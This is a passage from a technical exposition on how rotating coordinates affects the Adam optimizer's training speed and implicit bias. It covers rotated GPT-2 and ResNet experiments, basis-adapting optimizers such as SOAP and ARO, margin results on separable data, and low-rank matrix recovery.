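Training a network in rotated coordinates directly tests whether Adam benefits from the standard basis. Xie et al. and Zhang et al. each trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on a randomly rotated loss and compared the result with ordinary training. SGD would do equally well on either loss. Adam did worse on the rotated loss in both studies, but Zhang et al. also found some rotations that did not hurt Adam and one that helped it.

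### Rotating the gradient and rotating the step back

There is no need to rewrite the network in new coordinates. Zhang and colleagues keep the weights $w$ in the standard basis and repeat four operations at every step:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ as usual.
2. Rotate it to get $\tilde g = Rg$.
3. Let Adam update its two moments with $\tilde g$ and produce a step $\tilde\Delta$.
4. Rotate the step back and apply it, so that $w$ becomes $w + R^\top\tilde\Delta$.

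Since $Rg$ is the gradient of the rotated loss at the point $Rw$, the weights follow the same path as a run on the rotated loss, rotated back into the standard basis. Weight decay doesn't depend on the coordinates, so it can act on $w$ directly.

The full matrix $R$ is far too large to store for this model, so Zhang and colleagues shuffle the gradient's entries at random, cut the shuffled list into about 161,000 blocks of 768, and multiply every block by the same random 768-by-768 rotation. Shuffling and rotating blocks both preserve lengths and angles, so together they make a true rotation. This method requires storing only one matrix of about 590,000 entries and a record of the shuffle. Applying the rotation takes about $10^{11}$ multiplications instead of $10^{16}$.

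Each rotated coordinate mixes only 768 of the original ones, whereas a uniformly random rotation would mix all 124 million. Zhang and colleagues varied the block size to test whether this was enough mixing, and found that the harm to Adam levelled off at block sizes well below 768.

Rounding errors could also make a rotated run look worse than it should. To limit them, the researchers rotated in single precision and switched off FlashAttention, a fast attention routine that increases rounding differences. Their control was SGD, which is rotation-equivariant, so any gap between its rotated and unrotated runs must come from numerical error. Without FlashAttention, the two SGD runs performed identically.

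Xie and colleagues use a different shortcut. They shuffle the parameters, arrange them in a three-dimensional box, rotate along each of the three sides, flatten the box, and then repeat the whole process once. A box with sides about 500 parameters long would hold the whole model, so three small matrices are enough to mix every parameter with every other.

### Rotated Adam against AdaSGD

Xie and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 100,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Adam progressed fastest. AdaSGD, which has one second moment for all parameters, was slower, and rotated Adam was the slowest. So in a random basis, giving each coordinate its own step size worked worse than using one step size for all of them.

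The learning rate doesn't seem to be the cause. All three optimizers used the same peak rate of 0.0006. At half that rate, all three did worse. At three times the rate, Adam improved, rotated Adam got worse, and AdaSGD failed to train.

Xie and colleagues also measured the (1,1)-norm of the Hessian, which serves as the smoothness constant in their bound for Adam. For AdaSGD, the corresponding quantity is the largest curvature. They also measured the norm for ResNet18, an image network they trained on CIFAR-10. The figures appear to be per parameter.

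| Optimizer | Quantity in its bound | GPT-2 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | (1,1)-norm | 2.35 | 0.0036 |
| Rotated Adam | (1,1)-norm after rotation | 14.37 | 0.987 |
| AdaSGD | largest curvature | 4.24 | 1.54 |

Lower values should mean faster training, and the values rank Adam, rotated Adam and AdaSGD correctly on both networks. On GPT-2, rotated Adam has the highest value and was the slowest of the three. On ResNet18, both its value and its training loss fall between those of the other two. With batches of 256 images and a learning rate tuned separately for each optimizer, the final losses were 0.036 for Adam, 0.049 for rotated Adam, 0.072 for SGD and 0.079 for AdaSGD. Rotated Adam also reached a lower loss than AdaSGD at the other three batch sizes, but with batches of 16 its loss was higher than SGD's.

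The norm is much less informative about the size of the effect. Rotation multiplied it by about 6 on GPT-2 and by about 270 on ResNet18, yet Adam fell behind AdaSGD only on GPT-2. Each value also comes from the last checkpoint of that optimizer's own run, so the differences reflect where each run ended up as well as the rotation. The sharper constant, adaptive smoothness, cannot explain the GPT-2 result.

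### How widely a rotation mixes the weights

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on OpenWebText and two image classifiers on ImageNet: a vision transformer with 22 million parameters and ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet18. Rotating the whole parameter space slowed GPT-2's training by 16% and the vision transformer's by 96%, but barely affected ResNet-50's.

The GPT-2 figure is modest. In Orvieto and Gower's runs with a model of similar size, SGD ended at more than twice Adam's perplexity. If the two set-ups are comparable, much of Adam's lead over SGD on language models does not depend on the standard basis. Zhang and colleagues mostly kept one set of hyperparameters for all runs, but they tried two other values of $\beta_2$ on GPT-2, and both made the rotated run worse. The large runs were too expensive to repeat with several random seeds.

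They suggest that ResNets gain little from the standard basis and that this may be why SGD has long competed well with Adam on such networks, though they say this needs more evidence. The effect appears somewhat larger for ResNet18, where rotation raised Adam's final loss by about a third at a batch size of 256. But Xie and colleagues stopped those runs after 20 passes through the data to bring out differences in speed, while the ResNet-50 runs lasted for 100.

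Zhang and colleagues then restricted which weights the rotation could mix. They compared four scopes:

- global, which mixes all the parameters of the network;
- layer-wise, which mixes only parameters of the same layer (with queries, keys and values as separate layers);
- input-wise, which mixes only weights that leave the same neuron, meaning one column of a weight matrix;
- output-wise, which mixes only weights that enter the same neuron, meaning one row.

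On the two transformers, global rotation performed worst, followed by layer-wise, input-wise and output-wise rotation. Output-wise rotation did not harm any of the three networks, and it slightly improved GPT-2. Adam therefore seems to gain very little from separate step sizes within a row. This supports methods that save memory by sharing second moments among a neuron's incoming weights.

Zhang and colleagues applied the layer-wise rotation to one type of layer at a time to find where the damage came from. Most types contributed a little, and the embedding matrix contributed the most. They suspected that word frequency was the reason, since the rotation mixes the weights of common tokens with those of rare ones. When they rotated only within each token's row, the damage became unnoticeable, as one would expect from the frequency argument for the output matrix.

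Rotating the value matrices of the attention layers hurt more than rotating most other types of matrix, and restricting the rotation to single rows did not help. Output-wise rotation may therefore be harmful for some matrices, even though it is harmless for the network as a whole.

A rotation of the residual stream would be output-wise for the matrices that read the stream and input-wise for those that write to it, so it does not correspond exactly to any of these scopes. The experiments therefore suggest that the choice of stream coordinates matters little to Adam's speed for the matrices that read the stream, but they do not settle whether it matters for those that write to it.

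Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowdown under global rotation to a loss of adaptivity. At the end of the GPT-2 runs, they found that Adam's second moments were closer together after a global rotation, because each then combines the gradients of hundreds of parameters from all over the network. Adam's step sizes therefore vary less from one coordinate to another. But this loss of adaptivity can hardly be the whole cause. If all the second moments became equal, Adam would turn into scalar-Adam, so losing adaptivity should bring rotated Adam down to about AdaSGD's level. In the GPT-2 runs of Xie and colleagues, rotated Adam did worse than AdaSGD.

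### A basis taken from the gradient

A random rotation can show that the standard basis is better than a typical one. To test whether it is the best, Zhang and colleagues tried a basis that depends on the gradient. For each layer, they compute the singular value decomposition of the gradient matrix, $G = USV^\top$, run Adam on the rotated gradients $U^\top GV$, and rotate each update back. They recompute $U$ and $V$ every 250 steps.

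GPT-2 trained considerably better in these rotated coordinates than in the standard basis, with little overhead. The idea came from GaLore, which saves memory by keeping only the gradient's largest singular directions. The rotation changes the axes without discarding any directions.

The experiment probably understates how much such a basis can help, because the singular vectors go out of date between updates and the pseudocode carries the old moments into each new basis without converting them. Zhang and colleagues present the method as proof that a better basis exists, not as a practical optimizer.

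### Four explanations put to the test

A theory of Adam that explains these results must use a property of the loss or the updates that changes with the basis and is more favourable in the bases where Adam trains faster. Most assumptions in convergence proofs, such as convexity and ordinary smoothness, stay the same under rotation, so they cannot explain the differences. Zhang and colleagues examined three published assumptions that do change, along with a measure based on the Muon optimizer. They compared GPT-2 in the standard basis with GPT-2 under a global rotation, under an output-wise rotation, and in the singular-vector basis.

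Several proofs, including Kingma and Ba's original one, assume a limit on the largest entry of any batch's gradient. To estimate this limit, the researchers took the final checkpoint from each run, computed gradients on 1,000 batches in that run's coordinates, and recorded the largest entry. Global rotation made it much smaller, because rotation spreads out large entries. For example, an entry of 1 spread over 768 coordinates becomes 768 entries with a typical size of 0.036. A smaller limit gives a better guarantee, so Adam should have done better after a global rotation, but it did worse.

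Other theories assume that the Hessian is approximately block-diagonal, so that each weight interacts mainly with the weights in its own block, such as a row or a layer. A global rotation would destroy this structure, but an output-wise rotation would preserve it.

The full Hessian is too large to compute, but multiplying it by a vector with one nonzero entry gives a single row. Zhang and colleagues averaged such rows over 5,000 batches and grouped the entries by whether they linked that row's weight to others in the same neuron, elsewhere in its layer, or in other layers. In the standard basis, the same-neuron entries were far larger than the rest. Global rotation erased this pattern, but the output-wise and singular-vector rotations kept it.

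So far this fits Adam's performance, except that Adam does better in the singular-vector basis than in the standard one. But the theory also requires the small entries to be negligible, and they are not. The researchers calculated how much each group of entries changes one slope of the loss when all the weights move slightly. In random directions, the entries for other layers contributed about five times as much as those for the same neuron. Along the optimizer's own update, the entries for other layers contributed about 16 times as much as those for the rest of the layer and over 400 times as much as those for the same neuron. These ratios are rough because they come from averages in which positive and negative contributions cancel.

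Small entries can dominate because there are so many of them. A row that reads from GPT-2's residual stream has 768 weights, and the rest of the model has about 160,000 times as many. In a random direction, independent contributions add up in proportion to the square root of their number, so the entries outside the row can match its combined contribution even if they are one four-hundredth as large.

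Zhang and colleagues estimated the (1,1)-norm from the same sampled rows by adding up the absolute entries in each row and averaging the sums. Consistent with the theory, global rotation raised the norm and slowed Adam, as in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, while the singular-vector basis lowered the norm and helped Adam.

The paper's account of the output-wise rotation is confusing. It describes slightly better performance and a "reduced" norm, which would be a third success for the theory, yet it counts the case as a failure. The figure caption also reports no correlation for this rotation. The passage makes sense only if "reduced" means that the norm got worse, which would mean it rose. Even then, the failure rests on a small improvement in a single run, so it is weaker evidence against the (1,1)-norm than the global rotation is against bounded gradients.

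**The orthogonality of the update.** The nonzero singular values of a Muon step are all equal, and Muon often trains faster than Adam. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested how close Adam's steps in each basis come to having equal singular values. They resumed training from a checkpoint for 500 steps, took Adam's step for each weight matrix before the learning rate and weight decay were applied, rotated it back to the standard basis, and computed its singular values. They measured the spread of these values with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean and is zero when all the values are equal.

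In the earlier example of a common and a rare fact, Adam's step is the identity matrix when the facts lie on the axes, and its coefficient is 0. After the rotation, the step is the matrix of ones that missed the rare fact. Its singular values are 2 and 0, so its coefficient is 1.

In GPT-2, the coefficient was lowest in the singular-vector basis and highest under the global rotation, with similar values in between for the standard basis and the output-wise rotation. This order almost exactly matches the order of Adam's performance. The coefficient also dropped each time the researchers recomputed the singular vectors. Several other measures of orthogonality gave similar results, and the order held for most of the weight matrices.

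This is the best match of the four, but it comes from only four bases, and one of them nearly guarantees the result. If Adam did no averaging and the singular vectors were always up to date, its step in that basis would be exactly Muon's, with a coefficient of zero. The global rotation is more informative because it isn't designed to make the singular values unequal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that more orthogonal steps speed up training. The orthogonality may also be a result of whatever makes a basis good, rather than the reason training is faster.

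### Optimizers that choose their own basis

SOAP is a practical optimizer based on the idea of the singular-vector experiment. It runs Adam in a basis of eigenvectors computed from past gradients. Gong and colleagues tested a simplified version, which rotates only one side of each matrix, on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They tuned AdamW's learning rate, then matched the size of the other optimizers' steps to AdamW's. The rotated version reached a lower loss than Adam without rotation.

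They repeated the comparison with three other update rules: the sign step, a rule that divides each row by its length, and Sinkhorn normalization, which rescales rows and columns in turn. Rotation helped all three. On average, adding a rotation changed the final loss more than replacing an average update rule with the best of the four.

Their own optimizer, ARO, does not use eigenvectors. It chooses a rotation to suit the update rule, aiming for a step that lowers the loss quickly to first order. If $M_t$ is the momentum matrix and $f$ is the update rule, the new rotation is

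$$R_t = \mathrm{qr}\!\left(M_t\, f(R_{t-1}^\top M_t)^\top\right),$$

where $\mathrm{qr}$ returns the orthogonal factor of a matrix. The formula combines the momentum with the step that the rule would take in the previous basis. The weights then move against $R_t f(R_t^\top M_t)$.

With an accurate method for computing the orthogonal factor, ARO's rotation gave a lower training loss than the eigenvector basis, by about 0.02 for the sign step, 0.008 for Sinkhorn and 0.003 for Adam. For Adam, the eigenvectors were therefore close to the best rotation that Gong and colleagues found. When the factor was computed with a faster but less stable method, ARO's advantage was much larger, mostly because numerical errors hurt the eigenvector versions more.

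A rotation with a larger predicted first-order decrease in loss is not always better, because the prediction ignores curvature. When Gong and colleagues tried ten extra optimization steps to improve the rotation for the sign step, the predicted decrease rose but the final loss hardly changed. They also report that maximizing the predicted decrease too aggressively makes training unstable.

In larger runs, AdamW needed 1.3 to 1.35 times as many steps as ARO to reach the same loss, and Muon needed 1.1 to 1.15 times as many. These runs included models that use up to 8 billion parameters per token and training sets up to eight times the size that a common rule of thumb recommends. ARO's developers, who reported these figures, tuned AdamW's learning rate on full-length runs for all but the largest model. They note that other new optimizers' gains have shrunk with scale in independent benchmarks.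 ARO's default version also pairs the rotation with Sinkhorn instead of Adam, so the comparison with AdamW does not measure the effect of the rotation alone. The small GPT-2 comparison is better evidence of that effect because only the rotation differs.

### Less curvature along the step

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, measured what a better direction gains in a single step. For a weight matrix with gradient $G$ and Hessian $H$, subtracting a step $Z$ lowers the loss by approximately

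$$\langle G, Z\rangle - \tfrac12\langle Z, H[Z]\rangle ,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The first term is the gain that the slopes predict. The second is a penalty for curvature, which grows if the step runs up the steep walls of a valley.

They trained a language model with 124 million parameters using Adam and Muon, after searching for the best learning rates. Because Muon learns faster, they compared the two at equal validation loss rather than at the same step. The gains predicted from the slopes were similar, but Adam's curvature penalty was consistently higher.

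A larger penalty could come from a longer step or from a direction with more curvature. The steps were nearly equal in length, but the curvature along the step, $\langle Z, H[Z]\rangle$ divided by the step's squared length, was on average 1.76 times as high for Adam as for Muon. For example, if both steps had a first-order gain of 1 and Muon's penalty were 0.3, Adam's would be about 0.53, so Muon's step would lower the loss by 0.7 and Adam's by about 0.47.

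The approximation matched Adam's actual progress closely and slightly underestimated Muon's. In further runs on artificial text, Adam's disadvantage in curvature was larger when the frequencies in the data were more unequal. This agrees with the evidence that Muon learns rare associations better than Adam.

The result is relevant to the choice of basis because an idealized Muon is a simple normalized update in the basis of the gradient's singular vectors. It suggests that such a basis helps by avoiding curvature rather than by making the initial descent steeper. But Wang and colleagues did not run Adam in rotated coordinates, and each optimizer's curvature comes from its own training path. To test whether the curvature penalty explains the differences that Zhang and colleagues found, one would have to measure it for Adam in the standard, random and singular-vector bases.

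Adam works better in the standard basis than in a random one, but some other bases work better still. The standard basis seems to help largely because its axes separate weights that benefit from different step sizes, such as those for common and rare tokens or those in different layers. Within a single row of weights, a random basis usually works just as well. The bases that clearly beat the standard one are all derived from the gradients, differ between layers and change during training, so these experiments have not identified a fixed basis in which Adam would work much better.

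## How the choice of coordinates changes the solution Adam finds

A large network usually has many weight settings that fit its training data equally well but can give different answers on new inputs. The optimizer helps determine which of these settings training reaches, an effect called implicit bias. Because Adam is not rotation-equivariant, a change of coordinates can lead it to a different solution, whether or not it also changes the speed of training.

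### The largest margin

A linear classifier on separable data is a simple setting with many perfect solutions. Each example has an input vector $x_i$ and a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x_i$. With $z_i = y_ix_i$, the prediction for example $i$ is correct when $w\cdot z_i$ is positive. The data are separable if some $w$ classifies every example correctly.

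Training minimizes the average logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-w\cdot z_i})$. Once $w$ classifies every example correctly, making it longer always lowers this loss, so the weights grow without limit while the loss approaches zero. The predictions depend only on the direction of $w$, so the direction that the weights approach determines which classifier training produces.

That direction depends on the normalized margin,

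$$\frac{\min_i\, w\cdot z_i}{\lVert w\rVert} .$$

A linear classifier's ℓ2 margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. Older results show that gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that full-batch Adam approaches the largest ℓ∞ margin instead. Their theorem assumes that $\epsilon = 0$, that $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$, and that the learning rate shrinks towards zero slowly enough for its sum over all steps to be infinite.

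Suppose the data consist of a positive example at $(3,1)$ and a negative one at $(-3,-1)$. Both have $z = (3,1)$, so the gradient always points along the line through $(3,1)$. We start from zero weights:

- Gradient descent moves $w$ along $(3,1)$. The boundary is 3.16 from each example, the largest distance possible for a line through the origin.
- Adam moves $w$ along $(1,1)$, as in the earlier example with the gradient $(3,1)$. The boundary is 2.83 from each example.
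- If we first rotate the data by 45 degrees, Adam's direction in the original coordinates becomes $(1,0)$, with a boundary 3 from each example.

All three classifiers label every training example correctly. Adam's classifier labels a new input at $(-1,2)$ positive, while the other two label it negative.

A short argument for sign descent explains where the ℓ∞ norm comes from. Let $\gamma$ be the largest ℓ∞ margin, and let $u$ be a classifier that attains it with no weight larger than 1. To keep the algebra simple, we use the exponential loss $L$, the average of $e^{-w\cdot z_i}$, which behaves like the logistic loss late in training. Its gradient $g$ is minus the average of $e^{-w\cdot z_i}z_i$. Since $u\cdot z_i \ge \gamma$ for every example,

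$$\gamma L \;\le\; -g\cdot u \;\le\; \lVert g\rVert_1 .$$

A small step of sign descent lowers the loss by about $\eta\lVert g\rVert_1$, which is at least a fraction $\eta\gamma$ of the loss. After steps whose learning rates add up to $S$, the loss has fallen by a factor of at least about $e^{\gamma S}$, so every $w\cdot z_i$ must be at least $\gamma S$, apart from lower-order terms. No weight has moved by more than $S$. The ratio of the smallest $w\cdot z_i$ to the largest absolute weight is therefore close to $\gamma$, the highest value any classifier can reach. The same argument, with the ℓ2 norm for both the gradient and the weights, gives the ℓ2 margin for normalized gradient descent.

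Zhang, Zou and Cao checked the theorem on 50 random examples in 50 dimensions. After a million steps, Adam had reached the largest ℓ∞ margin but not the largest ℓ2 margin, while gradient descent had done the reverse. They generated ten data sets and used the one on which the two solutions differed most, so the difference is usually smaller than in their plots.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the question beyond linear models. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, so the weights can again grow without limit while the predicted labels stay the same.

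### How ε and batch size affect the margin

Setting $\epsilon$ to zero changes the solution Adam reaches in the limit. As the loss approaches zero, so do the gradients, and any positive $\epsilon$ eventually dominates Adam's denominator. Earlier work proved that Adam then converges to the solution with the largest ℓ2 margin, as gradient descent does. But Zhang, Zou and Cao also ran Adam with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, and after a million steps it was still at the ℓ∞ solution.

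Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, reconciled the two results by calculating how long each stage lasts. They assumed full batches and a learning rate proportional to $1/t^a$. For $a$ between 1/3 and 1, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient after a number of steps of order

$$\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{1/(1-a)} ,$$

and at that point the classifier is still close to the largest ℓ∞ margin. Raising the ℓ2 margin to a fixed level that no ℓ∞-optimal classifier reaches takes far longer, a number of steps that grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$. Suppose the learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt t$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-16}$ then makes the first stage about four times as long, but roughly squares the length of the second.

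The second stage is slow because the gradients are tiny by then and the weight vector is already long, so turning it takes a lot of movement. In practice, training would usually stop well before Adam reached the ℓ2 solution.

Small batches can matter much sooner. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam with one example per step and $\epsilon = 0$. They trained it on four positive examples:

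$$(1,1,1,1),\quad (2,2,2,-2),\quad (3,3,-3,-3),\quad (4,-4,4,-4).$$

In each example, all entries have the same absolute value. The gradient from a single example is a multiple of that example, so its squared entries are all equal. Adam's second moments are then the same for every coordinate, so Adam scales all coordinates of the update equally. Baek and colleagues proved that on data of this kind, Adam with one example per step approaches the largest ℓ2 margin, as gradient descent does. Here the weights approach the proportions 19 : 13 : 11 : 5. Full-batch Adam adds the four gradients before squaring, which makes the squares unequal, and it approaches the largest ℓ∞ margin. Every classifier with that margin has equal first and second weights, for example $(8,8,7,1)$.

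Most data sets lack this structure. On ten random examples in 50 dimensions, one-example Adam approached a third direction, closer to the ℓ2 solution than to the ℓ∞ one. Baek and colleagues describe that direction, in the limit as $\beta_2$ approaches 1, as the one with the largest margin under a norm that depends on the data. One-example Adam is still not rotation-equivariant, because it rescales each coordinate separately. Rotating the four examples above would make their entries unequal, so the proof would no longer apply.

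Signum approaches the largest ℓ∞ margin at any batch size if its momentum constant is close enough to 1. Full-batch Adam has the same implicit bias, but the ℓ∞ result is a poor guide to Adam when gradient noise is large, as it usually is in language-model training.

### Weight decay and the cube of allowed weights

Language models are usually trained with weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing forever, and the margin results do not cover that case. Zhang, Zou and Cao describe a related result by Xie and Li (2024), which shows that if AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of a problem with an ℓ∞ constraint. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, but it may not be the global minimum.

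We can find the constraint from AdamW's update. Once the weights have stopped moving, the adaptive step and the decay must cancel, so for every weight

$$\lambda w_i = -\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}} .$$

Suppose the gradient is exact. If the loss still has a slope along $w_i$ at the limit, the ratio on the right is the sign of that slope, and $w_i$ is exactly $1/\lambda$ or $-1/\lambda$. If the slope is zero, the ratio can settle at any value between −1 and 1, so $w_i$ can lie anywhere between those two limits. These are the first-order conditions for the problem

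$$\text{minimize } f(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert_\infty \le \frac1\lambda .$$

At the typical value $\lambda = 0.1$, no weight ends up larger than 10 in absolute value. The allowed weights therefore fill a cube, which makes the solution depend on the choice of axes.

For example, let the loss be half the squared distance from $w$ to the point $(30, 5)$. AdamW with weight decay $\lambda = 0.1$ stops at $(10, 5)$ because it cannot move the first weight past 10. If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the target becomes $(17.7, 24.7)$ and both weights stop at 10, which is $(14.1, 0)$ in the original coordinates. Gradient descent with the same weight decay ends at $(27.3, 4.5)$ in either coordinate system.

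The limit describes the end of a long run. With a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight that starts at zero and always moves in the same direction reaches only 6.3 after 10,000 steps. A typical weight has noisier gradients and moves more slowly.

### Rotated data and curved boundaries

Adam's bias can help when the best classifier is not linear. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, start from an example that earlier researchers used to show this. In the plane, the negative examples form one cluster to the left of the origin, and the positive examples form two clusters to the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. The best boundary bends around the negative cluster. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent such a boundary, but training it with gradient descent produces a straight one,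 while Adam produces a bent one that is closer to the best.

DePavia and colleagues then rotated the data by $\pi/32$ radians, or 5.6 degrees. After the rotation, Adam also learned a straight boundary, but it was further from the best boundary than the one gradient descent learned. They also proved that for any rotation, however small, there are data of this kind on which sign descent learns a bent boundary before the rotation and the line $x_1 = -x_2$ after it.

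For example, suppose the directions of steepest descent for the input weights of two hidden neurons are $(1, 0.05)$ and $(1, -0.05)$. The sign of the small second entry depends on whether the neuron responds more to the upper or the lower positive cluster. Gradient descent moves the two neurons' weights in almost the same direction. Sign descent moves them in the perpendicular directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so the neurons come to respond to different clusters and the network can bend its boundary between them.

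After a rotation of 5.6 degrees, the two directions become $(0.99, 0.15)$ and $(1.00, 0.05)$. All four entries are now positive, so sign descent moves both neurons along $(1,1)$. The neurons no longer reflect the difference between the clusters, and their shared direction is worse than the one gradient descent would have used. If every neuron lines up with $(1,1)$ or its opposite, the boundary is the line $x_1 = -x_2$.

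Rotating a network's inputs is equivalent to rotating every row of its first weight matrix, since $W(Ux) = (WU)x$. In the GPT-2 experiments, rotations within rows did not slow Adam down. This is compatible with the finding about input rotations, which concerns the solution to a problem designed to be sensitive to the axes rather than the speed of training on text. A rotation that doesn't slow training could still change what a network learns.

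DePavia and colleagues analysed sign descent with exact averages over the data, training only the hidden layer. They also found similar behaviour in experiments with Adam, finite samples and networks in which all parameters were trained.

They restore the bent boundaries by changing the basis in which Adam runs. Before training, they compute the gradient $g$ at many randomly sampled weight settings, average the matrix $gg^\top$, and use the eigenvectors of this average as the new basis. As in SOAP, this basis rotates with the gradients, provided the weights are sampled from a rotation-invariant distribution. They prove that, with this change of basis, any deterministic method that uses only gradients learns a boundary that rotates with the data.

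Gradient descent is equivariant but learns a straight boundary, so equivariance alone would not have produced the bent one. The eigenvector basis works here because it also suits Adam's separate step sizes. The full matrix is far too large for a language model, but the analysis extends to Shampoo and SOAP.

### Recovering a hidden matrix

In classification on separable data, the weights only approach a solution. Singh studied a problem with many exact solutions whose quality can be measured. The task is to recover a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The matrix has 1,600 entries, far more than the number of measurements, so infinitely many matrices match them. The model is a product $UV^\top$ of two 40-by-40 matrices that start near zero, and the loss has no term that favours low rank.

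Gradient descent nevertheless tends to find solutions of low rank. In a simplified model, a singular direction of the product with current size $s$ and target size $s^*$ grows at a rate proportional to $s(s^*-s)$. Suppose two directions have targets of 2 and 1 and both start at one millionth. When the first reaches 90% of its target, the second has reached only about 0.004. Gradient descent therefore fits the measurements as well as it can with a few large directions before the small ones grow enough to matter. Adam weakens this ordering because it takes larger steps, relative to the gradient, in coordinates where the gradient is small.

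The table shows results for nine optimizers, averaged over three random seeds. The recovery error is the solution's distance from the hidden matrix divided by that matrix's norm, so an all-zero solution would score 1. The effective rank measures how many singular values contribute substantially. The second column refers to rotations of the inner dimension that $U$ and $V$ share.

| Optimizer | Equivariant | Recovery error | Effective rank | Steps to fit the data |
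|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 | 3.0 | 19,800 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 | 4.5 | 3,000 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.201 | 5.4 | 3,200 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 | 7.0 | 2,533 |
| Lion | no | 0.425 | 10.6 | 19,000 |
| Signum | no | 0.445 | 7.8 | 19,600 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 | 12.8 | 18,133 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.543 | 10.7 | 2,667 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 | 14.4 | 400 |

All nine optimizers fitted the measurements almost perfectly, but every equivariant optimizer recovered the hidden matrix better than every non-equivariant one. Adam was by far the fastest, while Scalar-Adam took eight times as many steps.

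Singh chose each optimizer's learning rate by its recovery error, which requires knowing the hidden matrix. The rate hardly matters for Adam, whose error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at all five rates Singh tried, but it matters a great deal for some of the equivariant methods. Gradient descent's error rose to 0.44 at a rate of 0.03, and Muon's was 0.91 at the rate that fitted the data fastest. The table therefore shows what each optimizer can achieve with a well-chosen rate, not what a user who doesn't know that matrix should expect.

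### Separating equivariance from unequal step sizes

Adam and scalar-Adam differ only in how they share second moments, so Singh could build a continuous path between them. With $\bar s$ for the square root of the average second moment, the denominator of Adam-$p$ is

$$\big(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon\big)^{p}\,\big(\bar s+\epsilon\big)^{1-p} .$$

At $p = 1$ this is Adam, and at $p = 0$ it is scalar-Adam apart from a negligible term. Lowering $p$ from 1 to 0 gradually makes the step sizes more equal and leaves momentum unchanged. With the best learning rate for each $p$, the recovery error fell steadily from 0.570 at $p = 1$ to 0.201 at $p = 0$. The error also fell steadily at four of the five learning rates Singh held fixed.

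This path from Adam to scalar-Adam equalizes the step sizes and also makes the optimizer equivariant. To separate the two effects, Singh tested row-pooled Adam, which is equivariant here but keeps different step sizes for different rows. Its error was 0.461, which closes about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Singh attributes that 30% to Adam's lack of equivariance and the rest to unequal step sizes.

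Pooling also equalizes the step sizes within each row, so part of the 30% may come from that rather than from equivariance. The share depends on the measure, since row pooling closed about 60% of the gap in effective rank.

Another of Singh's experiments changes only the basis. On 12 matrix problems, Singh ran Adam from a starting point and from four randomly rotated copies of it, all representing the same initial product. Rotation changed Adam's final matrix by 33% of its size on average, although the rotated and unrotated runs both fitted the measurements. Signed permutations, under which Adam is equivariant, changed the final matrix only by rounding error. Gradient descent and scalar-Adam each reached the same final matrix from every copy.

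But the rotated solutions were no worse. Adam's average recovery error was 0.544 without rotation and 0.537 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. This is expected because the random starting weights have the same distribution in every basis. Dividing each entry separately harms recovery similarly in any basis, so Adam's poor recovery does not come from an unlucky choice of axes. The basis determines which of many similarly poor solutions Adam reaches.

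### Exceptions to the pattern

Signum can recover the hidden matrix without being equivariant. Its error was 0.445 after 20,000 steps, but fell to 0.054 when Singh stretched the learning-rate schedule to 40,000 steps, and to practically zero at 60,000. On larger problems, from 64-by-64 to 256-by-256, signum recovered the matrix almost exactly in all ten seeds with 40,000 steps. Recovery requires a large initial learning rate. At a third of that rate, the error stayed between 0.65 and 0.72 however long the schedule was.

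Shampoo, by contrast, is equivariant, but on the larger problems its error was higher than Adam's at four of the five sizes. This may be partly because Singh did not tune the damping added to Shampoo's matrices. Another equivariant method, which Singh designed, also did worse than Adam on the original problem, with an error of 0.61. The remaining seven optimizers kept the original pattern at every size, in which gradient descent, scalar-Adam and Muon had lower average errors than Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor.

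Equivariance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good recovery. Equivariant update rules differ in how quickly they enlarge small singular values relative to large ones. Muon, which gives all singular values the same weight, recovered the hidden matrix best when its rank was exactly 3. When Singh added a spread of smaller components, gradient descent did better than Muon once those components made up more than about 4% of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared entries).

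Real data rarely have exactly low rank, so Singh also had the optimizers fill in missing entries in four hyperspectral images, which record each pixel's brightness in a hundred or more bands of the spectrum. As the learning rate decreased, scalar-Adam's solution moved steadily closer to gradient descent's, but Adam's stopped getting closer. The remaining distance between Adam's solution and gradient descent's was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two runs of gradient descent with different learning rates. With each method at its best learning rate, Adam predicted the missing entries better on some images and gradient descent did better on others.

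### Twins in attention heads and LoRA

The query and key matrices of an attention head have the same internal symmetry as $U$ and $V$. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair started with the same function and saw the same data in the same order, but in one of them Singh applied a random rotation to the query and key matrices of every head before training. Singh also trained pairs that differed by a perturbation of $10^{-7}$ instead of a rotation, to show how far small numerical differences alone can drive two runs apart.

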